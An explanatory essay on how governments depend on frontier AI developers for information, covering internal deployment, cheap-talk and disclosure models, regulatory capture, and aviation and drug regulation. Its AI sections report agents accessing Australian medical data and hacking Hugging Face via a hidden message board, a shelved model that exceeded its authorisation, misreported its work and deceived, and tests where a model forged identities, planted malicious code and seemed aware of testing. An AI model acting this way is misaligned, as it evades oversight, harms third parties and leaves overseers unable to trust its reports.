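# Governments' dependence on AI developers for information about frontier progress

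## What AI developers know before governments do

Governments depend on a handful of AI developers for much of what they know about *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. The best-known developers of these models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers build and test the models in private. They may use one for months before selling it, and some they never sell. Officials deciding whether to regulate, buy or defend against these systems work mostly from the products on sale and what the companies tell them. More recently, officials have also had tests that some developers let government staff run, and reports that a few laws require.

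Economists call this kind of situation an *information asymmetry*, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. In the textbook case, the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer has to guess. The buyer can at least have a mechanic inspect the car, but a government official may not know that a new AI system exists to be inspected.

### Three gaps

A government may not know whether a model exists, what it can do, or where its developer's progress is heading. These are separate facts, but they are easily confused. The third is the developer's *capability trajectory*, the rate and direction in which its models are improving, including models still in training.

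Officials can learn that an unreleased model exists without learning what it can do or what models will follow it. In August 2026, OpenAI told a news outlet that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A ministry official reading this would learn that Astra existed and that OpenAI was worried about its abilities but had not finished assessing them. The official would learn nothing about the models that would come after it.

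For a legislature, the most awkward gap is probably not knowing where AI development is heading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, points out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and pass. Even a lawmaker with perfect knowledge of today's models would therefore be writing rules for models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

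### What each side can see

An AI developer's staff know which models are finished and which are in training. They also know what data went into them, what the next training runs will look like, which research methods worked, how the models scored on internal tests, and what went wrong. Managers forecast what the next models will do because they have to decide how much to spend on them. Developers keep much of this private for legitimate reasons. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security, but add that withholding information about training data can also conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material.

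Developers can also know about incidents before governments do, even when those incidents involve data a government holds. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, accessed medical data held by the Australian government. The company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an opinion piece in the newsletter Transformer.

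Outsiders have less information than developers. They can see released models, the models' scores on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), chip purchases, data centre construction and job advertisements. The evidence about hardware is the most reliable. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of whether governments could still restrain AI development if they wanted to, explains that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and that a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced chips. Data centres of that size are hard to hide, but what runs inside them is easier to conceal.

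Developers know much more than governments do, but their knowledge is also incomplete. They cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model, and models sometimes do worse on tests than they do elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after working together for months and leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. A government official who knew everything the company knew would not have known about the message board either.

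### Why a release produces evidence and internal use does not

*Internal deployment* means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without a public release. The model is past the experimental stage and writes code, analyses data or helps with research, but only for the people who built it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that regulators see least of this kind of use because of where evidence comes from.

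When a developer releases a model and says the model refuses to help with cyberattacks, some users complain in public, researchers test it, journalists write about it, and rival companies have a strong incentive to look for its faults. If the developer's claim is false, somebody will probably notice. The regulator does not have to trust the developer or ask it anything, because the evidence comes from people the developer does not control.

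When a developer makes a claim about a model that only its employees use, everyone who could contradict the claim works for the company. According to Kwon and Casper, information about such a model leaves the company only when the company chooses to share it. California and New York have passed laws requiring summaries of the risks from internal use, but companies write these summaries themselves.

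Testing the public product does not solve this problem, because the developer's internal version may be different. Developers often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, whereas the public version is trained to refuse some requests. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and start new training runs. An evaluator could therefore measure the public version accurately and still greatly underestimate what the internal version can do.

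Regulators also have more trouble knowing what to examine, and when, if a model is used internally. A release has a date and a version number, but an internal model can go from experiment to daily tool without a clear moment of deployment, and its developers can keep changing it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January, then is retrained daily and gains new tools through February. By March, even an honest assessment may no longer describe the system in use.

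The claim that internal deployment generates no outside signals is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face did get a signal, and the Australian government eventually did too. But a regulator who learns about models from the damage they do does so only after the harm has occurred, and a model that stays within its bounds or conceals its actions well produces no such evidence.

### Two developers with the same product

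In a hypothetical case, two developers, Alder and Birch, sell equally good assistants at the same price, and each owns 100,000 AI chips. Alder is selling its best model. Birch finished a model a full generation better last spring, but decided not to sell it and gave it to its own researchers instead. An official who could see only the developers' products, prices and chip counts would not be able to tell that Birch is ahead.

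Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, sell identical products and own 100,000 chips each. A government could not tell from the products, benchmark scores or user reports whether one of them had a better model that it had not released. Chip counts may be more informative, since better models have usually taken more computing power to train, but they can still mislead. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, as researchers find more efficient methods. If Birch's methods were one year ahead, Alder would need between 300,000 and six million chips to match it, but invoices and satellite photographs would show two companies of the same size.

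Using the hidden model would not necessarily expose Birch either. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on only a few chips. Birch's researchers would no doubt want to run many copies, but from outside that would look much like serving customers.

Birch might hire fewer junior programmers because the model does their work, or more security staff because the company now has something worth stealing. An official who noticed would have only a hint, since changes in hiring can have several ordinary explanations, such as a tight budget.

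The most likely sign of Birch's lead is its next product. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of public releases, since developers use their best systems to build the next ones. Birch's next release should therefore come sooner than Alder's, or be better. By the time the official learns of the lead this way, Birch will have held it for months and may have a newer model it hasn't released.

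The hardware gives a rough idea of what either company could have trained, but not which of them did. Real companies leak more information than Birch does, because staff change jobs and talk to friends, and some talk to reporters.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Something close to Birch's situation came to light on 28 September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and observers expected the new version to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

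OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company shelved the model because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorisation" and at telling users what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Jackson adds that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, and was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

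The public learned that OpenAI had a more advanced model at about the same time as it learned that OpenAI would not release it. It had only a few sentences from OpenAI about what the model could do. As for the direction of development, OpenAI cancelled the product but said that it would keep using the same base model to create later versions of GPT-6. As Jackson complains, outsiders have to take the company's word on whether the repairs work and whether the model stays contained in the meantime.

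On the day of the Journal's story, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which had already been released. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the meaning of the result is debatable. People outside OpenAI can debate it because they can use the model, but only those with access to GPT-6.1 Astra can do the same for that model.

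The case does not establish that governments were uninformed. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" but does not discuss whether any official had heard of the model beforehand. Some government body may well have known of it, or tested it, under a confidential arrangement. The only firm conclusion is that the public learned of the model's fate from a newspaper.

### Information, expertise and authority

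Bengio and colleagues sort the difficulties facing AI policymakers into four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. They count undisclosed training data and obstacles to outside scrutiny as information asymmetries. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot build their own copy to check a developer's claims, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. These information asymmetries are separate from the gaps in scientific understanding, and fixing either problem would not fix the other.

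Weak technical capacity inside institutions belongs in the fourth category and should be kept separate from the second. A ministry that receives a thousand pages of test results but employs nobody who can read them has information but lacks expertise. If its engineers can read the results and conclude that the model is dangerous, but the ministry can only write a letter, it lacks authority. Jackson's objection to the Astra decision is about authority. It would stand even if OpenAI had told every government everything, because the company would still have made the decision.

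The public bodies that deal with developers hold these three things in different proportions.

- The US Commerce Department's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as NIST, its parent standards agency, records, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported.
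- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy and leads the 2026 US framework for reviewing models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian government networks and services such as power and water.
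- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

CAISSI has expertise but little authority. Its tasks, according to NIST's official page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Because the agreements are voluntary, what the centre sees under them depends on the developer's consent. The European Union has more formal power. In August 2026 it gained the right to inspect models due for release in the bloc, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers, according to a news article posted by US Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

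Kwon and Casper explain why authority of that kind does not automatically give a regulator the information it lacks. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its remit, then demands documents, then judges them. To establish that a model that never leaves the company falls within its remit, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do, and what the staff use it for. But it has no power to demand those facts until it has established its remit. Even a regulator with the right to ask for everything has to know which company to ask, and about which model.

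## How an interested source can mislead without lying

A regulator that knows which developer to ask, and about which model, still has to decide how much of the answer to believe. The developer has a stake in what the regulator does next, and it can mislead without saying anything false, either by being vague or by sharing some test results and withholding others. Economists have modelled both tactics since the early 1980s, and their models give exact results for how much an official can learn from a source that uses them.

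### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker can make it without penalty and the listener cannot check it, as when a company says its next model will be a big step forward. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender who knows some fact sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, stresses that each side's payoff depends on the fact and the action but never on the message, so exaggeration carries no penalty of its own.

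Let the sender be a developer and the receiver an official. The fact the developer knows is how strong a response its unreleased model calls for, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest available). The official considers every value equally likely. If the true value is θ, the official wants to take action θ, while the developer wants the official to take action θ + b, where b is the developer's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wanted. Both know b, and for now b is positive, so the developer always wants a somewhat stronger response than a fully informed official would choose.

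Suppose b is 0.1. If the official believed exact figures, a developer whose model warranted 0.3 would report 0.4 and get what it wanted. But the official can anticipate this and subtract 0.1, the developer can anticipate that and add 0.2, and so on, so no exact figure can be credible.

Two vague words can be. Suppose the developer says "low" when the truth is below some cutoff x, and "high" when it is above. The official responds with the middle of the range, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". A developer exactly at the cutoff must not care which word it uses, or developers near it would switch words. It wants x + b, so x + b has to lie halfway between the two actions:

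x + b = x/2 + 1/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the official's two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A developer at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it does better by admitting "low".

A third word would not work. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides, Wolitzky (2024) shows that, in general, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. Here 4b is 0.4, so three ranges would need a scale at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 long, but the scale is only 1 long.

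Even so, hearing one of two words helps the official considerably. An official who hears nothing does best to choose 0.5, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. With "low" and "high" the error falls to 0.031. As the bias grows the cutoff falls, and when b reaches 0.25 the cutoff is 0. Every developer would then say "high", and the official would learn nothing. Economists call this babbling. A developer doesn't have to be a fanatic to have a bias that large, since it is only a quarter of the scale.

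Wolitzky notes that babbling is also possible at any smaller bias. If officials ignore everything a developer says, the developer has no reason to say anything informative, so the officials are right to ignore it.

The official in this model knows the developer's bias and allows for it, so the official's beliefs are correct on average but lose detail. This loss hurts the developer too, because its expected loss is the official's error plus b². It would also be better off if it could make itself believed. An official is misled in the ordinary sense only if they misjudge the bias.

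If the official instead promised to do whatever the developer recommended, the developer would always ask for θ + 0.1. The squared error would be 0.01, a third of the sceptical official's.

| Developer's bias b | Levels it can credibly report | Official's expected squared error | Error if the official does as told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
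| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 | 0.063 |

Deference beats scepticism in every row of the table, and it would still beat complete ignorance until the bias reached about 0.29. So officials who defer to a better-informed company need not be lazy or corrupt. But they have to commit to deferring, because an official who hears "0.4" and knows that the bias is 0.1 will want to act on 0.3. All their errors will also favour the developer, and they need to be right that the bias is small.

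Officials can learn more from a biased developer by asking it to compare options. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who wants to sell either of two goods and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which good is better, though not how good either one is, and this comparison raises the chance of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3. A developer that wants a contract for either of two models might likewise tell an official truthfully which is safer. Wolitzky doubts how robust the result is, because even a slight preference between the goods could determine what the seller says.

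### Evidence that an official can check

At one extreme is cheap talk, where the sender can lie without penalty. At the other, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can check whatever it shows. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two as ends of a continuum, and much of what developers tell governments probably falls between them. A company caught lying to a ministry may face lawsuits or lose trust. But while officials can check a claim about a finished model by rerunning a test, they cannot check a prediction about next year's model this way.

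A developer that is free to withhold results may still be unable to mislead by showing only the good ones. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) showed this with a model of an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, who can conceal data but cannot falsify it. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year, and economists call the result *unraveling*.

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, has run a safety test with scores from 1 to 10, all equally likely. High scores are reassuring, and Alder wants officials to leave it alone. If an official took silence to mean an average score, 5.5, Alder would reveal any score of 6 or more. Silence would then mean a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so Alder would also reveal a 4 or a 5. That leaves 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so Alder would reveal a 3 and, by the same reasoning, a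 2. Alder would stay silent only if it scored 1, so the official would know that silence meant a 1.

If this worked in practice, governments would hardly need reporting laws, because they could assume every withheld result was bad and wait for companies to disclose the rest.

### Why silence often works

The argument holds only if the official knows there is something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that his model assumes the listener can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a listener who is unsure how much data the informant holds, which Ronald Dye did in 1985. Dye found that, in that case, an informant can reveal good news and hide bad news, even from a listener who knows the informant may be doing this.

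Alder's test now has a continuous score between 0 and 1, and the official thinks there is a probability q that Alder never ran it. Alder's silence could therefore mean that it has no result to report. Alder will hide any score below the one that the official infers from silence, and that cutoff is √q/(1 + √q). If the official is 50% sure that Alder ran the test, Alder can hide the worst 41% of results. At 90%, it can still hide the worst 24%, and even at 99%, it can hide the worst 9%.

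When a company uses a model only internally, officials may not know that it has anything to disclose. An official who has never heard of the model won't notice the company's silence about it. A list of which models exist and which tests their developers have run is therefore valuable even without the results, because officials would know that a developer who shows no results for a listed test is withholding them.

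A company may also stay silent to protect trade secrets, and an official often cannot tell this from embarrassment. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models informants who privately know what disclosure would cost or gain them. Uncertainty about these costs can even lead informants to systematically disclose unfavourable news. An official should therefore be slow to assume that a company that admits bad news has disclosed everything.

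In a second version of Milgrom's model, the listener can absorb only some of the informant's evidence, so the informant shows the most favourable pieces. If Alder has run 40 tests and an official has time for five, Alder will show the five best results. The official can infer that the other 35 are no better than the worst of these five, but not whether they are mediocre or alarming.

Finally, unraveling depends on officials being suspicious. According to Hagenbach and Saucet, uninformed parties learn everything provided that they read incomplete disclosure with scepticism. That may be harder for an agency that relies on a company's goodwill for its next meeting, since the company may stop inviting officials who treat every gap as an admission of guilt.

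*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of hidden quality in AI products, reports that voluntary disclosure is often incomplete in practice. Sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or obscure it with complexity. Makers of healthier foods, for example, tend to volunteer nutritional information, while makers of unhealthy ones often don't. Sellers of AI systems can similarly advertise the benchmarks on which a system does well and say little about its limitations.

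When companies disclose risks, readers may learn what companies in general worry about but little about what has gone wrong at any one of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared corporate filings with records of AI incidents. The share of companies disclosing any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. But companies rarely began to disclose a type of risk after an incident of their own. They took up new risks together, after the release of ChatGPT.

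### When rival informants help

An official could guard against this by asking both Alder and its competitor, Birch, just as courts hear both sides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between informants with checkable evidence brings out everything relevant. They found that a sophisticated official who knows the subject and the informants' interests may not need competition, because scepticism can already bring out the relevant information. For an official without those advantages, competition is not enough in general, though it helps when the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

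Gentzkow and Kamenica give the simplest statement of the condition from that work, which is that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one informant wants it known.

Suppose Alder and Birch both discover that a widely used safeguard against misuse can be switched off. If only Birch's products rely on it, Alder will bring the proof to the official, but neither company will if both rely on it. A third developer with the same safeguard would also stay silent. Companies that compete for customers still share an interest in leaving an official's mistake uncorrected when it benefits the whole industry.

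A rival also can't reveal what it doesn't know. Alder may be eager to expose Birch's unreleased model, but it has no more access to that model than the official has. Public-interest groups and academics often want the bad news known, but they don't have it either. A Birch employee who disagrees with the company may be the only person who has the evidence and wants to share it.

In theory, cheap talk can also work when there are several informants. Wolitzky describes an arrangement nicknamed "shooting the senders", in which two informants report on the same fact and the official takes an action they both hate if their reports differ, so both tell the truth. Wolitzky concedes that the assumption behind it is not necessarily realistic. It also requires an official willing to carry out the threat and two informants who know the same fact, which is rare when the fact concerns a model inside one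 company.

Having more experts available can even leave a decision-maker worse off. Thordal-Le Quement models this with a decision-maker who pays to consult experts one after another, some honest and some biased. A biased expert who fears a second opinion has a reason to sound like an honest one.

### Capture, expertise and error

People who think that companies have misled a regulator often call it capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define *regulatory capture* more narrowly. They use it to mean regulation that moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of that industry. Anyone alleging capture should therefore define the public interest in falsifiable terms, then show that policy moved away from it and that industry deliberately did enough to have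 plausibly caused the move. Showing that a company benefited from a rule is not enough, because the rule may have been an official's mistake, or a good rule that happened to suit the company.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' federal regulator, because it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things." Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of regulatory capture, proves only that one interested observer predicted it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or wholly replaced, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm.

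*Information capture*, in its broad sense, means controlling a regulator's decisions by controlling the information it receives. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term more narrowly, for control through too much information. When US agencies write rules, they have to consider everything that interested parties submit, with almost no limit on the amount, whereas courts restrict the length of a brief and sometimes even its font. An industry can submit so much technical material that public-interest groups run out of money to answer it, and the agency then hears from only one side. Wagner stresses that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when nobody intends it. It also fits Milgrom's point about attention, because each additional document reduces the share that an official can read.

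An agency can come to favour a company without being flooded with information. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that capture need not involve corruption, since regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all make capture more likely, and that AI has all three. Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model in which an agency can learn about a complex field only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the field, the more the outcome favours the firm. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in regulating itself, for fear that the agency will use what it learns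 against it, so a tougher regulator may have less to observe.

*Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) goes further and argues that some openness to capture can be useful, because an interest group works harder to produce information when it has a chance of winning the official over. In that model, a legislature does best to appoint someone persuadable who starts out more hostile to the industry than the legislature is. This is hard to apply, because a legislature can rarely tell how persuadable an appointee is.

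Suppose an agency exempts internal models from a testing rule, and the exemption turns out badly. If developers lobbied for it knowing that it would harm the public, this may be regulatory capture. If they filed 40,000 pages that nobody else had the resources to answer, it is information capture in Wagner's sense, whatever they intended. If the agency could learn about internal models only by watching developers manage them, the result fits McCarty's model, which requires neither bribery nor excessive filings. If the developers sincerely told officials that their models were harmless, and the officials checked as well as they could, it was an honest error. The exemption could have any of these causes, or several at once, so an investigator cannot identify the cause from the outcome alone.

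### Which way a developer leans

AI developers have good reasons to play down danger, as an industry's critics usually expect, because an alarmed government may delay a release, demand tests or restrict sales. But a developer can also gain from alarm or excitement, which may bring defence contracts, public money for data centres, or rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

The last of these has a rough precedent in the American textile industry. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could explain this just as well. Similarly, an AI company that asks for strict rules may want to burden its rivals, or it may think the rules are needed. The motive makes no difference in the cheap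 talk model, because b measures only how far the developer's preferred response is from the official's. A developer that is sincerely more frightened than the public has a positive b, and officials have to discount what it says just as they would if it were greedy.

One company can also describe the same model differently to different officials in the same week. It has reason to call the model formidable when a defence ministry is choosing a supplier, and manageable when a regulator is deciding whether to delay the release. Both descriptions can be accurate, and an official who hears only one may not guess the other.

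If b is −0.1 instead of 0.1, the cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.7, and "high" becomes more precise than "low". When a company that wants lighter rules still says its model is dangerous, the official learns that the true level of danger is in the top 30% of the scale. The same statement from a company that wants stronger action rules out only the bottom 30%.

An official may not know which way the developer leans. Suppose a bias of 0.1 is equally likely to point up or down. The official then responds to "low" with an action of 0.26 and to "high" with 0.74. A developer that leans up says "high" whenever the truth is above 0.4, and one that leans down says it only above 0.6, so between 0.4 and 0.6 the word the official hears depends entirely on the developer's interest. The official's expected squared error is about 0.026, slightly lower than when everyone knew the bias pointed up, because the two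 kinds of exaggeration partly cancel. But they cancel only on average, over many developers who lean different ways, and governments deal with a handful who may all lean the same way.

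## How aviation, drug and bank regulators use industry data

Aircraft makers, drug companies and banks also know more about their products than their regulators do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and bank supervisors work mostly from data that companies give them, because producing it independently would mean repeating much of the industry's own work. The FDA, for example, rarely runs trials of the medicines it approves.

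Regulators normally rely on industry data, and governments have had decades to learn how to do it, but the results still vary a lot. They seem to depend heavily on whether officials see the raw data or only the company's conclusion, and on who pays the person who checks it.

### Delegated checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States has to show the FAA that the design meets safety standards. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, according to the FAA's proposed rule *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). After approval, manufacturers must still report many types of failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day. The FAA can refuse to certify a design, order changes to aircraft already in service, or ground them.

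The FAA does much of its checking through employees of the companies it regulates. At Boeing, staff known as authorised representatives judge for the FAA whether a design complies with the rules. Congress has encouraged such delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). By November 2016, four months before it approved the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

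The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly.

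In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly when close to stalling at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing's managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

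Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the change to MCAS many times, and that FAA staff had observed the new version during flight tests. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents. Separate groups inside the FAA had also received only fragments of information about MCAS, so hardly anyone there could see what the system did as a whole. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, but none dealt specifically with MCAS.

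Some of Boeing's vagueness about MCAS was deliberate. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. The committee concedes that the description was technically accurate, so Boeing played down a danger without saying anything false.

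Boeing also never told the FAA about one test result, though no rule specifically required it to. The company assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and counteract it within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance on a similar fault. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing cited this result in an internal document that it revised repeatedly between 2015 and 2018.

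The four-second reaction time mattered because Boeing used its assumptions about pilots to rate how dangerous a malfunction would be. It did not rate MCAS as hazardous enough to need a safeguard such as a second sensor. Applying the standard of one failure in a billion flight hours therefore depended partly on an assumed reaction time, and the international panel could find no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

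Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing another 157. In both cases, false readings from a sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS.

### Capture or ignorance

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on pressure to compete with Airbus, Boeing's faulty assumptions and concealment of information, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived "undue pressure". The committee attributed the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture.

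Its evidence only partly fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, for instance over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. With MCAS, though, the FAA seems more like an agency that didn't know what to ask. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's own draft review also found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no breach of the rules.

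If that is right, tougher managers at the FAA would not have been enough. They would also have needed a rule requiring Boeing to disclose the ten-second test and explain the redesign.

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which Congress passed in December 2020, directs the FAA to make manufacturers of large airliners disclose five categories of safety-critical information. The first covers any system that can affect the flight path without a command from the crew, such as MCAS. Another covers conditions the company has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic, which would probably include the simulator result. Manufacturers also have to report changes that materially alter earlier disclosures.

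The Act set up an expert panel with the power to enter manufacturers' premises, inspect unredacted records and interview employees. The Act also confirmed that the FAA could limit or end a company's delegated authority, and authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff. The FAA did not propose the detailed disclosure rule until January 2024.

The FAA also took back from Boeing the final check that each newly built aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Taking over this check did not solve the manufacturing problems. In January 2024 a panel flew off a MAX in mid-flight. That October, the inspector general concluded in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective.

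From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the final airworthiness checks on Boeing's jets in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so the FAA gave the job back to Boeing in July 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). Alternating checks is a fairly easy way to find out whether a company is more lenient than its regulator. However, it can't detect a fault that both of them miss, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the inspector general has since opened another audit of the FAA's oversight.

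The FAA itself now seems to do more of the difficult work of reviewing designs. In August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments (FAA, 2026).

### Medicines and the trials that journals never printed

Drug companies also design, pay for and run most of the tests of their own products. But the FDA sees much more of those tests than the FAA saw of MCAS. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application. Before it has any results, it must state in a protocol which outcome will count as success and how it will analyse the data. It then submits the raw data along with its conclusions, and FDA statisticians rerun the analysis. Inspectors can visit the clinics and compare the company's submission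 with patients' records. If the company breaks the rules, the FDA can reject the application, bar researchers from future trials or refer a case for prosecution.

This arrangement prevents a drug company from hiding a bad result the way Alder, the hypothetical developer, hid a bad test score. The FDA knows that a registered trial exists, so it will ask for the result if the company leaves it out. If the company swaps in a more flattering outcome, it will contradict its own protocol.

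Doctors don't have the FDA's files and depend on medical journals. Turner and colleagues (2008) measured how much difference this made in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the literature for an article matching each trial. Where they found one, they compared the published result with the FDA's.

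The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged 36 negative or questionable, and only 14 of those appeared, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Of the 14 articles, 11 presented the result as positive.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
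| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

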